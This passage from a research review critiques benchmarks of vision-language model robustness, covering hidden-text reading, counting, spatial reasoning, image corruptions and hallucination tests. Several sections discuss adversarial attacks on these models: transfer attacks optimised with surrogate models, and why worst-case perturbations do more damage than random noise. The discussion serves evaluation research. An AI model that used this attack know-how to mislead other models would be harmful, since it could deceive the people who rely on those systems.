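Researchers can avoid this bias by making hard images with a fixed recipe and checking that people can read them. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) did this with DecoyBench, a set of 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people checked the images, two per image. At 512 by 512 pixels, they read 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones without error.

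Six commercial models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families read the outlined text about as well as people in most tests. None read more than 1% of the shaded texts, even with a prompt describing the two layers and how to separate them. With that prompt, some models returned a second text more often, but it was usually unrelated to the one in the image. No image was chosen because a model had failed on it, so the scores are comparable across the six models, but they apply to only one style of lettering.

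When İncidelen and colleagues reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded texts. The models could therefore recognise the shaded letters, but not when sharp outlines covered them. This may also help explain VACoT-3B's success on hidden text, since resizing was the operation it used most often on AdvOCR.

### Reading or rewriting

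Models also misread text that has no misleading words or hidden layer, because they replace unusual strings with likelier words. Lee, Mohta and colleagues tested this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* on 1,706 documents from two collections, one of research papers and one of GitHub pages. They altered some of the longer words in three ways, rendered the pages as images and asked models to transcribe exactly what was written. For example, "standard" became "xkpmewqi" with random letters, "sdanartd" with the inner letters scrambled, and "stsnbard" with letters replaced by similar-looking ones.

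Lee and colleagues altered about one word in eight in the research papers. The next table shows how many points the word-level F1 score fell compared with the unaltered papers. GLM-OCR is a vision-language model specialised in reading documents, and Tesseract is a traditional OCR program.

| System | Random letters | Scrambled | Similar-looking letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.88 | 11.38 | 14.18 |
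| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.91 | 6.48 | 12.44 |
| GLM-OCR | −0.52 | −0.23 | 1.63 |
| Tesseract | 0.82 | −0.35 | 0.18 |

(A negative value means that the score rose slightly.)

The larger Qwen model copied random strings almost as well as ordinary words, so it could evidently recognize the letters. It did much worse on altered strings that still resembled real words. The accuracy of the OCR program Tesseract barely dropped on the same pages, so illegible print is an unlikely cause.

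The errors suggest that models rewrite altered words as the originals. When Qwen3-VL-235B misread a word with similar-looking letters swapped in, it wrote the original word 80% of the time. With random letters, which leave no trace of the original, this happened in fewer than 1% of errors. These percentages cover only errors, so they don't show how often a model rewrites words overall. GLM-OCR also restored the original in 66% of its errors on similar-looking letters, but it made far fewer such errors.

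The character-level score reflects little of this. Qwen3-VL-235B's score fell by only 3.08 points on similar-looking letters, a quarter of the fall in its word score, because a restored word shares most of its letters with the altered one. Lee and colleagues warn that this matters for legal and historical documents, where the exact spelling may be evidence.

Tests of attacked text can also overstate how well a model reads, because the model may guess damaged words. If noise damages the word "bakery" on a sign, a model may restore it from the few letters it can make out, and the scorer will count the word as read. The model can't restore a telephone number this way, because the legible digits don't reveal the missing ones. A test set with many common words will therefore tend to make a model look more robust than one with many numbers, even if the attack disturbs letters and digits equally.

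## Counting and spatial relations when the image changes

Blurring, warping or resizing an image might badly reduce a model's accuracy on questions about number and position, even when the change is not designed to cause mistakes. A model can restore a damaged word from the remaining letters, but it has no similar clues for separating two bicycles that have blurred together. Of four relevant benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, two alter images and two collect images in which objects are hard to count.

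### What each task needs from the image

The vision encoder turns each small patch of an image into a vector. If two distant birds fall inside the same patch, a single vector has to encode that there are two. Shrinking the image makes this more common. The count is wrong if the model merges even one pair of objects or counts one object twice.

A question about whether the bench is to the left of the door involves only two objects, but the model needs the position of each to answer it. The encoder must record where each image patch lies, the connecting layer must pass on this information, and the language model must use it.

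Rong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *UNICBench*, attribute many counting errors to small or crowded objects merging within patches, but they did not test this. A test could keep the number of objects fixed and vary only their spacing. They also report that higher resolution helps in crowded scenes but helps little in the densest ones, so low resolution is probably not the only cause.

### Which changes do the most harm

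Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of change to the images of two multiple-choice tests. Forty-two come in low, medium and high strengths, and the other seven, such as mirroring, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The table shows how many points of accuracy two of the families lost on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning.

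| Change | Qwen3-VL, low | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging (upsampling) | 2.31 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 30.56 |
| Elastic warping | 0.78 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 26.30 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 10.94 | 1.60 | 13.36 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 12.39 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 7.11 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Resampling and geometric changes lowered scores the most, while heavy JPEG compression lowered them by less than one point, even though it leaves visible blocks. Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, did more harm at its lowest strength than at its highest. On MMBench, a stronger version of a change did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of model-change pairs.

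In an optimised attack, less damage at a larger perturbation budget would suggest a poor search, because the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows. Corruption strengths are not nested in this way. A stronger blur produces a different picture, and the extra smoothing may hide some of the scrambling.

Reasoning at length before answering did not protect the models. Two "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, lost 29.5 and 30.8 points under the strongest upsampling, while the ordinary versions of the same sizes lost 26.3 and 30.2.

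Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", where "spatially" refers to the change in the image, not the subject of the question. They don't report separate scores for counting or spatial relations. The five MMBench categories with the largest average losses, led by image style and attribute comparison, don't include any about number or position. The results therefore don't show that models are more fragile on questions about position than on other questions.

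They hypothesize that the pattern arises because warping and resampling disturb the contents of each patch, while changes in brightness or compression leave the local layout intact. Their experiments do not test this. One test would be to move whole patches without altering their contents and compare the loss with that from an equally large distortion inside the patches.

### Questions that depend less on the image

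The second test, MMMU-Pro, has harder questions from subjects such as economics and pharmacy, with ten options each. Scores fell much less on this test. The strongest upsampling lowered the nine models' scores by an average of about 31 points on MMBench and about 9 on MMMU-Pro, so the reasoning questions seem much more robust.

Saxena and colleagues also ran both tests without any images, which few of the attack studies above did. This allows them to divide the loss by what the image had contributed:

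relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on changed images) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without images)

This is one minus chance-corrected retention, with a measured score in place of an assumed chance level. The substitution matters because models can score above chance without seeing the images. On MMMU-Pro the models averaged about 24% without images, while random guessing among ten options would score 10%. On MMBench they averaged about 41%.

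Adding the image raised scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The strongest upsampling removed 65.6% of that gain on MMBench and 72.9% on MMMU-Pro. The reasoning questions in MMMU-Pro therefore lost a slightly larger share of their gain, and their absolute drop was small because the image had added few points.

The measure becomes unstable when the image contributes little. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, or about 38 of the 532 questions, so a loss of 7.4 points under elastic warping counts as more than 100% of that gain. Averaged over all 133 settings, the model's error was −6.8%, which means it did slightly better on changed images than on clean ones, a difference that a few lucky guesses could produce.

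### When the correct answer changes too

All these comparisons depend on the right answer staying the same when the image changes, but some common changes alter it. The table shows five such changes applied to the bakery photograph.

| Change | Number of bicycles | Bench to the left of the door? | Words on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirror image | Same | Reversed | Same, but written backwards |
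| Top-bottom flip | Same | Same, though "above" and "below" are reversed | Same, but upside down and mirrored |
| Crop | May fall | Same if both objects remain | Some may disappear |
| Colour inversion | Same | Same | Same |
| Mild blur or noise | Same | Same | Same if still legible |

Colour inversion looks harmless here only because none of the questions is about colour. Inversion turns a red bicycle cyan, so "cyan" would be the correct answer to a question about the bicycle's colour in the altered image.

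Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers in every setting. Top-bottom flipping lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, colour inversion by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9. They take the drop from flipping as a sign that models have strong expectations about which way up things are. That may be so, but some of the loss could be correct answers marked wrong. If mirroring changed the right answer to 40 of the 869 MMBench questions, a model that made no mistakes would lose 4.6 points.

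Cropping might also explain part of the largest loss. Every model lost between 26 and 34 points under the strongest upsampling, even though enlarging a picture discards nothing. Shrinking the picture to 15% of its size destroys much of the detail, yet the four families lost only 5 to 10 points on average. This would be less surprising if the program enlarged each side of the image sixfold and then cropped it to its original size, because only 1/36 of the scene would remain. Saxena and colleagues describe the operation as interpolation and don't state whether they crop.

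Their main finding is weaker without upsampling, but it still holds. On MMBench, models lost more than 10 points in 58 cases, and resampling or geometric changes caused 38 of them. Upsampling alone caused 18. Without it, the other resampling and geometric changes still account for 20 of the remaining 40 cases, although they make up fewer than a fifth of the settings.

When changing an image might change the answer to a question, the simplest solution is to drop the question. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* when they altered images from existing test sets. Another option is to correct the answer key, for example by swapping "left" and "right" for mirrored images. This is also a stricter test, because a model that answers "left" for both the original and its mirror image cannot be using the positions of the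 objects.

### Position, size and direction

Fan and colleagues also created images for two simple tasks in their benchmark, V2R-Bench. In one, the model names an object from 90 categories. In the other, it identifies which of eight directions an arrow points, so guessing would score 12.5%. The images vary the position, size, angle and background of the object or arrow. They tested 21 models on a total of 428,000 images, including the altered test sets.

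LLaVA's accuracy fell as objects became smaller and levelled off once they covered about 1% of the image. Several models also judged arrows better near the edges than in the middle. Qwen2-VL scored 44.08% near the edges and 39.36% in the middle, and InternVL scored 30.26% and 21.58%. Fan and colleagues had expected the reverse, because vision networks should, in theory, perceive the centre of an image best.

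They then tested where the model loses the arrow's direction. They trained a linear classifier to read the direction from the image vectors, once before the connecting layer and once after it. If the classifier succeeds before the layer and fails after it, the layer has removed the information or made it harder to extract.

| Model | Direction read before the connecting layer | After it |
|---|---|---|
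| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.6% | 11.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91.2% | 20.7% |
| InternVL | 96.4% | 33.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 100% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% |

The encoders in the first three models recorded the direction well, so cutting the image into patches did not destroy that information. Fan and colleagues conclude that the connecting layer loses information irrecoverably. The test supports only a weaker claim, because a linear classifier can miss information that the language model can still use.

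The connecting layer can't be the only weak point either. Qwen2-VL's vectors still contained the direction in full, yet the model answered fewer than half of the arrow questions correctly, so its language model apparently failed to use that information. Fan and colleagues also found that some position errors occur without any image. When they gave language models a scene as a grid of words, LLaMA3-8B named the object in 99.96% of cases but gave its coordinates correctly in only 0.32%.

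V2R-Bench is less reliable for ranking models. In its main results table, LLaMA-3.2-11B and InternVL-Mono have identical accuracy in all eight columns, which suggests a mistake because the models come from different developers. The table also lists LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on arrows at different positions as 39.9%, but a separate comparison gives 15.33% for the middle of the image and 18.02% for the surrounding area.

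The robustness score has a problem of its own. One of its components is

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of the scores across all versions of an image.

Consistency is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model that is wrong every time has a standard deviation of zero and therefore perfect consistency. Phi3-Vision recognised only 1.8% of the rotated objects and still received an overall robustness score of 100, the same as GPT-4o, which recognised 29.8%.

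### How to score a count

Most counting tests use exact match, under which an answer is right only if it equals the true number. If a picture shows 101 birds, "100" and "3" both score zero. Mean absolute error separates them:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |answer − true count|

Here the first answer contributes an error of 1 and the second an error of 98. A third measure, the hit rate, accepts any answer within a chosen percentage of the true count. With a tolerance of 10%, an answer passes if

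|answer − true count| / max(1, true count) ≤ 0.10.

Since counts are whole numbers, this tolerance makes no difference below 10, where the hit rate requires an exact match. An answer of 8 for 9 objects is off by 11% and fails. The hit rate allows some error for larger counts, so an answer of 91 for 101 objects passes.

Rong and colleagues report all three measures for 21 models on 5,508 questions about images showing anything from a few aeroplanes to dense crowds. The models' ranking depends on which measure is used.

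| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Within 20% | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-241B | 21.9% | 40.5% | 57.1% | 59.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 20.3% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 90.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.2% | 32.8% | 50.5% | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.6% | 28.6% | 43.2% | 41.8 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 9.3% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 16,686.6 |

InternVL3.5-241B gave the exact answer most often, but GPT-5-mini's mean error was half as large. Images with more than 100 objects account for roughly 80% of GPT-5-mini's total error and 90% of InternVL3.5-241B's, although the published averages imply that they make up about 15% of the questions.

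A few absurd answers can have the same effect. Answering one million for a picture of 100 objects just once would add about 182 to the mean error over all 5,508 questions. The smallest InternVL model evidently gave some such answers, because its mean error on images with ten objects or fewer was only 4.5.

Rong and colleagues exclude answers without a usable number when calculating the error, and report their frequency separately. This would be a serious weakness in a test of attacks, because an attack that made a model refuse to count in the most crowded images could lower the mean error while making the model less useful. A fair comparison would need to either give such answers a fixed penalty or include only images for which the model gave a number both before and after the attack.

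### The robustness level of HoloCount

*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) divides 2,480 counting questions into three levels: basic counting, counting combined with reasoning, and robustness. The seven robustness subsets use different, harder images rather than altered copies, so *HoloCount* belongs with the hard question sets. The next table compares exact-match scores on these subsets with scores on plain questions about everyday objects.

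| Subset | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Kimi-K2.6 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (basic level) | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| Dense symbols on a blank canvas | 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Views from above | 23.9 | 68.8 | 78.9 |
| Objects under 32 by 32 pixels | 43.6 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Partly hidden objects | 58.3 | 61.2 | 64.1 |
| Absent objects | 95.2 | 95.6 | 90.8 |
| Unusual numbers of parts | 36.8 | 48.5 | 47.9 |
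| Lookalikes, such as plastic fruit | 67.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 |

The images of everyday objects (90.7%) and dense symbols (9.0%) differ in source, kind of object and size of count as well as in crowding, so crowding alone doesn't explain the difference between the two scores.

All the models score very low on exact match in the dense subset, but the other measures show differences between them. Qwen3-VL-32B gave the exact count on 3% of these images and came within 10% of it on 32%. Gemini-2.5-Pro had almost the same mean error (32.56, against 32.94 for Qwen3-VL-32B) but came within 10% only half as often.

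The best model on this subset, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was exactly right on 49% of images and within 10% on 82%, with a mean error of 10.46. Because no image in HoloCount has more than 149 objects, the answers within 10% can add only a limited amount to that mean, so the remaining 18 answers must have been wrong by more than 40 on average. Neither the hit rate nor the mean alone shows that the model usually counted well but was occasionally far off.

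Deng and colleagues conclude that models undercount in dense scenes because their encoders can't separate crowded objects. Mean absolute error doesn't record whether an answer is too high or too low, so it can't show undercounting. Rong and colleagues did look at the direction of errors and found the typical answer was often too low. Neither group tested whether the encoder is the cause.

Guessing affects scores on two of the subsets in opposite ways. In the subset on absent objects, the right answer is always zero, so a model that always answers "0" scores 100%. An attack could even raise this score, since attacked models may wrongly answer "0", as in Cui and colleagues' giraffe example. For the subset on unusual numbers of parts, Deng and colleagues chose pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a cat with three legs. A model that ignores the picture and gives the usual number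 scores zero.

When asked to count objects absent from the image, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored only 55.2%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.6%. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models become reluctant to answer zero, but their own results fit this poorly, because Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher (98.0%) than its 8B version (96.4%). The weakness may be specific to recent Gemini models.

HoloCount's reasoning level also includes questions that combine counting with position. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 67.9% when the question named a part of the picture, such as the bottom-left quadrant, and 63.7% when a box marked the area. It scored only 14.1% when the question gave the area as coordinates, while the smaller 7B version scored 25.6%. A larger model is unlikely to be worse at locating objects, so the coordinates may have been in a format that the 72B model handles poorly. A low score on a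 spatial question can therefore reflect how the question describes the position.

### Why average damage says little about an attacker

An attacker looks for the worst permitted change to an image, which is at least as harmful as the average change and can be far more harmful even when the average is mild. If 999 of 1,000 permitted changes leave a model's count correct and one makes it wrong, average accuracy is 99.9% but accuracy under attack is zero.

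A simplified calculation shows how large the gap between random and optimised changes can become. Suppose that changing any pixel value by ε moves a model's score for the right answer up or down by wε, regardless of the other values. If n values change at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total is typically about wε√n. An attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the effects add up to wεn, which is √n times as much. For an image of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, that is a factor of about 580. Real models do not respond this simply, but the calculation helps explain why LLaVA tolerated random noise far better than optimised changes.

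An attacker limited to the image changes in VLM-RobustBench could do more harm than its "worst-case drop" indicates, because that figure is measured by applying the same change to every image, while an attacker can choose a different one for each. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest upsampling turned 32.4% of all MMBench answers from right to wrong, and the strongest elastic warping turned 29.1%. An attacker who used whichever of the two worked better on each image would turn at least 32.4% of answers from right to wrong, and as many as 61.5% if the two never affected the same question.

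A model's large loss from corruption does not predict how well it will resist a faint attack. Strong warping moves objects and changes pixel values by far more than 8/255. A model could fail under warping and still resist small perturbations, or the reverse, so each kind of change needs its own test.

None of the four benchmarks includes image changes optimised against a model. The closest results come from attacks whose scores combine several kinds of question. QAVA's scores for number answers combine counting with reading, and PA-Attack's result on RealWorldQA does not separate out questions about the relative position of two objects.

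A direct comparison of counting and spatial relations would use the same photographs and attack budget for both, with one attack trying to change the count and the other trying to turn "left" into "right". The counting metric would also need care, because most models already get nearly every dense image wrong under exact match. An attack could hardly lower that score further, though it could still increase the mean error. On images with few objects, an attack that changes every count by one would reduce exact match to zero but raise the mean absolute error by at most 1.

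## Hallucination tests that cross scenarios with tasks: MMDT and its successors

Published results often list wrong counts and wrong positions as hallucinations. POPE uses the term only for objects that a model invents, but later benchmarks apply it to almost any statement that contradicts the image. *MMDT* (Multimodal DecodingTrust; Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these errors both by the task in the question and by the scenario meant to provoke the mistake. It also has a separate part with images optimised to mislead models, so it contains both a hard question set and a transfer attack.

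### One photograph in the grid

The five tasks are object recognition, counting, attribute recognition (such as colour or material), spatial reasoning and action prediction. The six scenarios differ in what they change.

| Scenario | What is special about the question or image |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | An ordinary photograph and question that three other models got wrong |
| Distraction | Red boxes drawn on the photograph |
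| Counterfactual reasoning | A question about how the answer would change if the scene were different |
| Co-occurrence | An expected object is missing, or two objects make an unlikely pair |
| Misleading | A false claim built into the question |
| OCR | Misspelt words, words that contradict the background, or false claims about a text |

One of the counting examples is a COCO photograph with two chairs, one dining table and one refrigerator. In the natural selection scenario, the model has to give the number of each. The distraction version adds red boxes that don't match the objects, such as a box around only one of the chairs, but the right answer stays the same. In the counterfactual version, the model has to count as if someone had removed two chairs and the refrigerator and added a table, so the right answer becomes no chairs, two tables and no refrigerator.

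The other scenarios don't use the kitchen photograph. For co-occurrence, Xu and colleagues edited objects out of photographs, such as the ball from a picture of a tennis racket, or generated pictures of unlikely pairs. For the misleading scenario, they wrote new questions. A comparable question about the kitchen would presuppose a third chair that isn't there, and the model would have to point out the error. The counterfactual scenario has no action questions, and the OCR scenario isn't divided by task, so 24 of the 30 cells contain scores.

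The scoring also varies from cell to cell. Most counting questions give partial credit, so a model that counts two of three kinds of object correctly earns two thirds of a point. Spatial questions have four options, so chance level is 25%. In the misleading scenario, the scorer marks an answer right if it contains a word such as "no" or "not". This rule agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 answers, but it lets a model pass a counting question without counting anything.

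### How the order of tasks changes

The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o, Gemini Pro-1.5, LLaVA and Amazon's Nova Pro.

| Scenario | Object | Counting | Attribute | Spatial | Action | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 17.3 | 48.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 | 14.2 | 22.5 |
| Distraction | 70.7 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
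| Counterfactual | 49.0 | 59.5 | 22.8 | 23.0 | – | 38.6 |
| Co-occurrence | 54.1 | 27.4 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 30.4 | 46.3 |
| Misleading | 41.1 | 27.6 | 62.5 | 41.9 | 37.3 | 42.1 |

Counting is the highest-scoring task in two scenarios and the lowest-scoring in two others. Spatial reasoning ranks first under co-occurrence and last under distraction. The order also changes within a single model, as GPT-4o scored 78.7% on counterfactual counting questions and 22.0% on misleading ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that most models do better on object recognition and struggle with counting. Their conclusion also covers image generators, which they tested separately. The models that answer questions averaged almost the same on both tasks across the five scenarios, with 46.4% for object recognition and 45.9% for counting.

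The choice of questions explains part of the reordering. Selecting questions that models fail lowers the scores of the models used as filters, as it did with AdvOCR, and here it also affects some tasks more than others. For natural selection, the researchers started with 2,000 candidates per task and kept 100 that all three filter models got wrong. Those models had answered 76 to 79% of the object candidates correctly but only 5 to 12% of the counting candidates, so the object questions that were kept had to be unusually hard, while the counting questions could be ordinary. This difference probably explains more of counting's large lead in this scenario than any skill at counting does.

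Selection also makes the scenarios hard to compare. Models scored far higher with red boxes (60.5%) than in natural selection (22.5%), but the distraction scenario started from easier questions, because it favoured those the filter models had answered correctly without the boxes. Over the full set of candidates, the boxes lowered each filter model's average accuracy by only 1.2 to 1.8 points, which gives little support to the claim that such boxes "easily trigger" hallucinations.

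The co-occurrence scores have a different weakness, which is that they are based on few questions. Judging from the published percentages, each model's counting score comes from about 55 questions, and the seven about historical scenes count for a third of it. One more right answer among those seven raises the counting score by almost five points.

Text reading is a scenario in MMDT rather than a task, so it can't be ranked against counting or spatial reasoning in the grid. The ten models averaged 41.9% accuracy on words that contradicted the background, such as "rainy" over a sunny scene, but only 16.3% on misspelt words such as "diffcult". The lower score is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that models transcribing text replaced altered words with the originals. The other half of the OCR questions test whether a model rejects a false claim about a text, which is closer to the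 misleading scenario than to reading.

### Images optimised against a model

For the adversarial part of MMDT, Xu and colleagues optimised images with an existing method called AttackVLM, whereas the red boxes and edited scenes were made without using a model's gradients. Each attack starts from a source image and a target image that differ in one respect, such as the object they show, and changes the source image until its vectors resemble the target's.

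They ran the attack on three surrogate models, LLaVA (a version with the Mistral language model), Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. They kept the images that fooled these surrogates (1,064 for object recognition, 607 for attributes and 277 for spatial reasoning) and showed them to ten other models. They did not attack counting or text reading. The object question was "What is in this image?", the attribute questions were yes-or-no, and the spatial questions again had four options.

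| Model | Object, clean | Attacked | Attribute, clean | Attacked | Spatial, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.00 | 97.74 | 94.89 | 93.08 | 54.15 | 53.79 |
| Gemini Pro-1.5 | 89.19 | 86.65 | 93.74 | 90.77 | 56.68 | 54.51 |
| Llama-3.2 | 88.25 | 88.82 | 93.90 | 92.92 | 54.15 | 48.74 |
| InternVL2 | 89.94 | 92.86 | 93.90 | 92.59 | 37.18 | 37.55 |
| LLaVA | 97.84 | 66.82 | 100.00 | 94.40 | 33.21 | 28.88 |

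The attack transferred poorly. Of the eight models with published clean scores, only LLaVA lost more than 3 points overall, and two scored slightly higher on the attacked images. Almost all of LLaVA's loss came from images computed on one surrogate, its Mistral relative. LLaVA named the object correctly in 26.1% of those images, compared with more than 95% of the images computed on the other two surrogates.

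Xu and colleagues describe most models as very vulnerable on spatial reasoning because attacked accuracy was lowest there. But accuracy was already low on clean images, and GPT-4o's fell by only 0.36 points under attack. On the surrogates, the attack succeeded least often on spatial relations, in 15 to 29% of cases, compared with 50 to almost 100% for objects. These results don't show that spatial reasoning is robust, because an attack aimed at the spatial answer might do much better. This attack brings two images' vectors closer together, which may carry over what an object is more easily than where it is.

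For most models, the overall score weights each task by its number of images, but for the two Nova models it is the plain average of three tasks. Nova Lite therefore ranks eighth of ten in the main results, at 79.6%. With tasks weighted by number of images, it would score 87.9% and rank second.

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on attacked images was 90%, while its averages in the hallucination scenarios ranged from about 25% to 58%. These scores don't show that odd questions do more harm than optimised noise. The attacked images are generated pictures with simple questions that GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly before the attack, whereas most of the hallucination questions were chosen because other models had failed on them. The hallucination part also gives no matching clean scores for the tested models, so readers can't calculate how much each scenario lowered accuracy.

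A third part of MMDT does include counting, though without optimised images. Under zoom blur, noise and pixelation, GPT-4o's counting accuracy fell from 44.2% to 22.5%, a relative drop of 49%. Its accuracy on objects, attributes and spatial relations fell by 12 to 14% in relative terms. MMDT again used only questions that filter models had answered correctly before the images were changed and wrongly afterwards, so the drops are larger than a random sample would give.

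### Three controlled pressures

Two benchmarks from 2026 vary the difficulty more deliberately. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (MIOH), by Min, Kim and colleagues, has 3,484 questions, each about several images. They cover existence, counting, attributes and position. A typical question is "In which image can you find exactly three zebras?"

Each task has a set of easy questions and three harder sets. In hard positives, the object is small or partly hidden. Hard negatives show scenes that suggest an absent object, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. The third set uses more images, with eight in the main results. The next table gives the accuracy of the two strongest of the 29 models tested. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

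| Task | GPT-5, easy | Hard negatives | Hard positives | More images | GPT-5, mean | Gemini-2.5-Pro, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 91.4 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| Counting | 55.0 | 54.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Attribute | 65.8 | 62.4 | 57.0 | 45.8 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Position | 88.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 34.1 | 67.1 | 66.6 |

Both models score highest on existence and lowest on counting, although Gemini's counting and attribute scores are nearly equal. With more images, position becomes the lowest-scoring task for both. If each question has five options, guessing scores 20%, and GPT-5 kept 21% of its above-chance accuracy on position and 45% on counting. Position may suffer most because each question requires the model to keep track of two objects and their arrangement in every image.

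Min and colleagues note that the average counting score hardly changed under the first two pressures, and they attribute this to a floor effect, meaning that scores so close to guessing have little room to fall. This is reasonable, since the average was only 24.3% on the easy questions, although it rose to 29.5% on hard negatives and 27.0% on hard positives. A floor effect can't explain GPT-5's results, because it answered 55.0% of the easy counting questions correctly and lost only 0.7 and 3.5 points on the two harder sets. Either these pressures barely affect its counting or the harder sets happen to contain easier counts.

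The researchers also tested whether showing several images together causes errors that showing one would not. They asked the existence question about each image separately, combined the answers, and compared them with the answers to a single question about all the images. Every model they compared was more accurate when asked about the images separately. So some of what MIOH measures as hallucination is a failure to keep track of several images, which the attacks on single images do not test.

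### Four causes with one task each

*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has a separate task for each of four of the reasons models hallucinate. It contains 4,678 images and about 50,000 questions.

- Co-occurrence: the image lacks an object that usually accompanies another, such as the wheels under a skateboard.
- Language priors: an object has an unexpected attribute, such as a squirrel covered in spiky quills.
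- Comparison between images: something in the second of two images has moved, changed or disappeared, or is new.
- Fine detail: the image contains many objects of the same kind, and the model has to count them.

They edited real photographs for the first three tasks, and people checked the edits. They then tested eleven open-weight models twice, once with a direct question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how many models improved with reasoning and the scores of Qwen3.5-27B, the larger of the two newest Qwen models tested.

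| Cause | Qwen3.5-27B, direct | With reasoning | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 48.0 | 46.4 | 5 of 11 |
| Language priors | 56.3 | 59.5 | 9 of 11 |
| Comparison between images | 79.9 | 73.7 | 2 of 11 |
| Fine detail (dense counting) | 69.3 | 61.8 | 0 of 11 |

Qwen3.5-27B did best at comparing images and worst on objects that were absent from scenes where they would usually appear. Counting was its second-best task in ReactBench, whereas it was GPT-5's worst in MIOH. The question formats explain some of this difference. ReactBench combines yes/no, multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and on dense counting the models averaged 67.2% on yes/no questions but only 28.4% on short answers. Qwen3.5-27B's counting score of 69.3% is therefore not the share of images in which it gave the right number.

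The wording of the questions mattered as much as the edited images. Average accuracy on the unexpected attributes was 67.7% with a direct question and 78.1% when the question reminded models of what is normal, for example that squirrels have soft, grey fur. Zhou and colleagues had expected the reminder to lower accuracy. Accuracy fell to 22.5% when the question offered two wrong options, such as "soft and grey or liquid", and the right answer was "neither". That question tests whether a model will reject the options it is given, as well as what it can see.

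### When one error has several names

These benchmarks treat counting as a kind of hallucination, while many comparisons of accuracy under attack list the two separately. An older benchmark, VHTest, also explicitly includes counting. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines eight modes of hallucination: existence, shape, colour, orientation, text reading, size, position and counting. It classifies any factually wrong answer about one of these properties as a hallucination.

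Their definition of an existence hallucination compares two sets. If O is the set of objects in the image and O′ the set that the model identifies, the model hallucinates whenever

O′ ≠ O,

that is, when it misses an object or invents one. Their opening example is a picture of three lamps in which a model reports two. This is a counting error, but one lamp is also missing from O′, so it is an existence error too. In the bakery photograph, a model that reports four bicycles has likewise both miscounted and invented a bicycle. A misread letter on the sign falls under hallucination as well, although no object is missing or invented.

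VHTest's results don't count a failure twice, because each question belongs to one mode. Double counting can occur when a table lists "hallucination" as a column next to "counting" and "text reading". Suppose an attack makes 100 answers wrong, of which 30 are wrong counts, 20 are misread words and 50 are claims about absent objects. If the hallucination column follows the broad definition, it contains all 100, and the three columns add up to 150 errors. An average over the columns also gives counting and reading more weight than intended. MME's hallucination subset has the same problem, since it includes number and position.

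A narrower label avoids this. For example, Cui and colleagues' scores on attacked POPE images can go into a column called "object existence" without overlapping with counts or words. Reporting a single hallucination rate under the broad label would also hide large differences between abilities. When GPT-4V answered VHTest's questions in its own words, its accuracy was 54.7% on position, 42.7% on existence, 36.7% on text and 21.3% on counting.

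### Sorting errors by cause

One could argue that the overlap matters little because errors should be sorted by cause rather than by skill. A model may miscount because its vision encoder merges two bicycles, because it defaults to four legs for a cat, or because the question contains a false number. All three are counting errors, but sharper image input would help only with the first. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue for matching remedies to causes. They recommend training on images with missing objects and unexpected attributes to address co-occurrence and language priors. To address errors in fine detail, they recommend that models mark each object and check the total.

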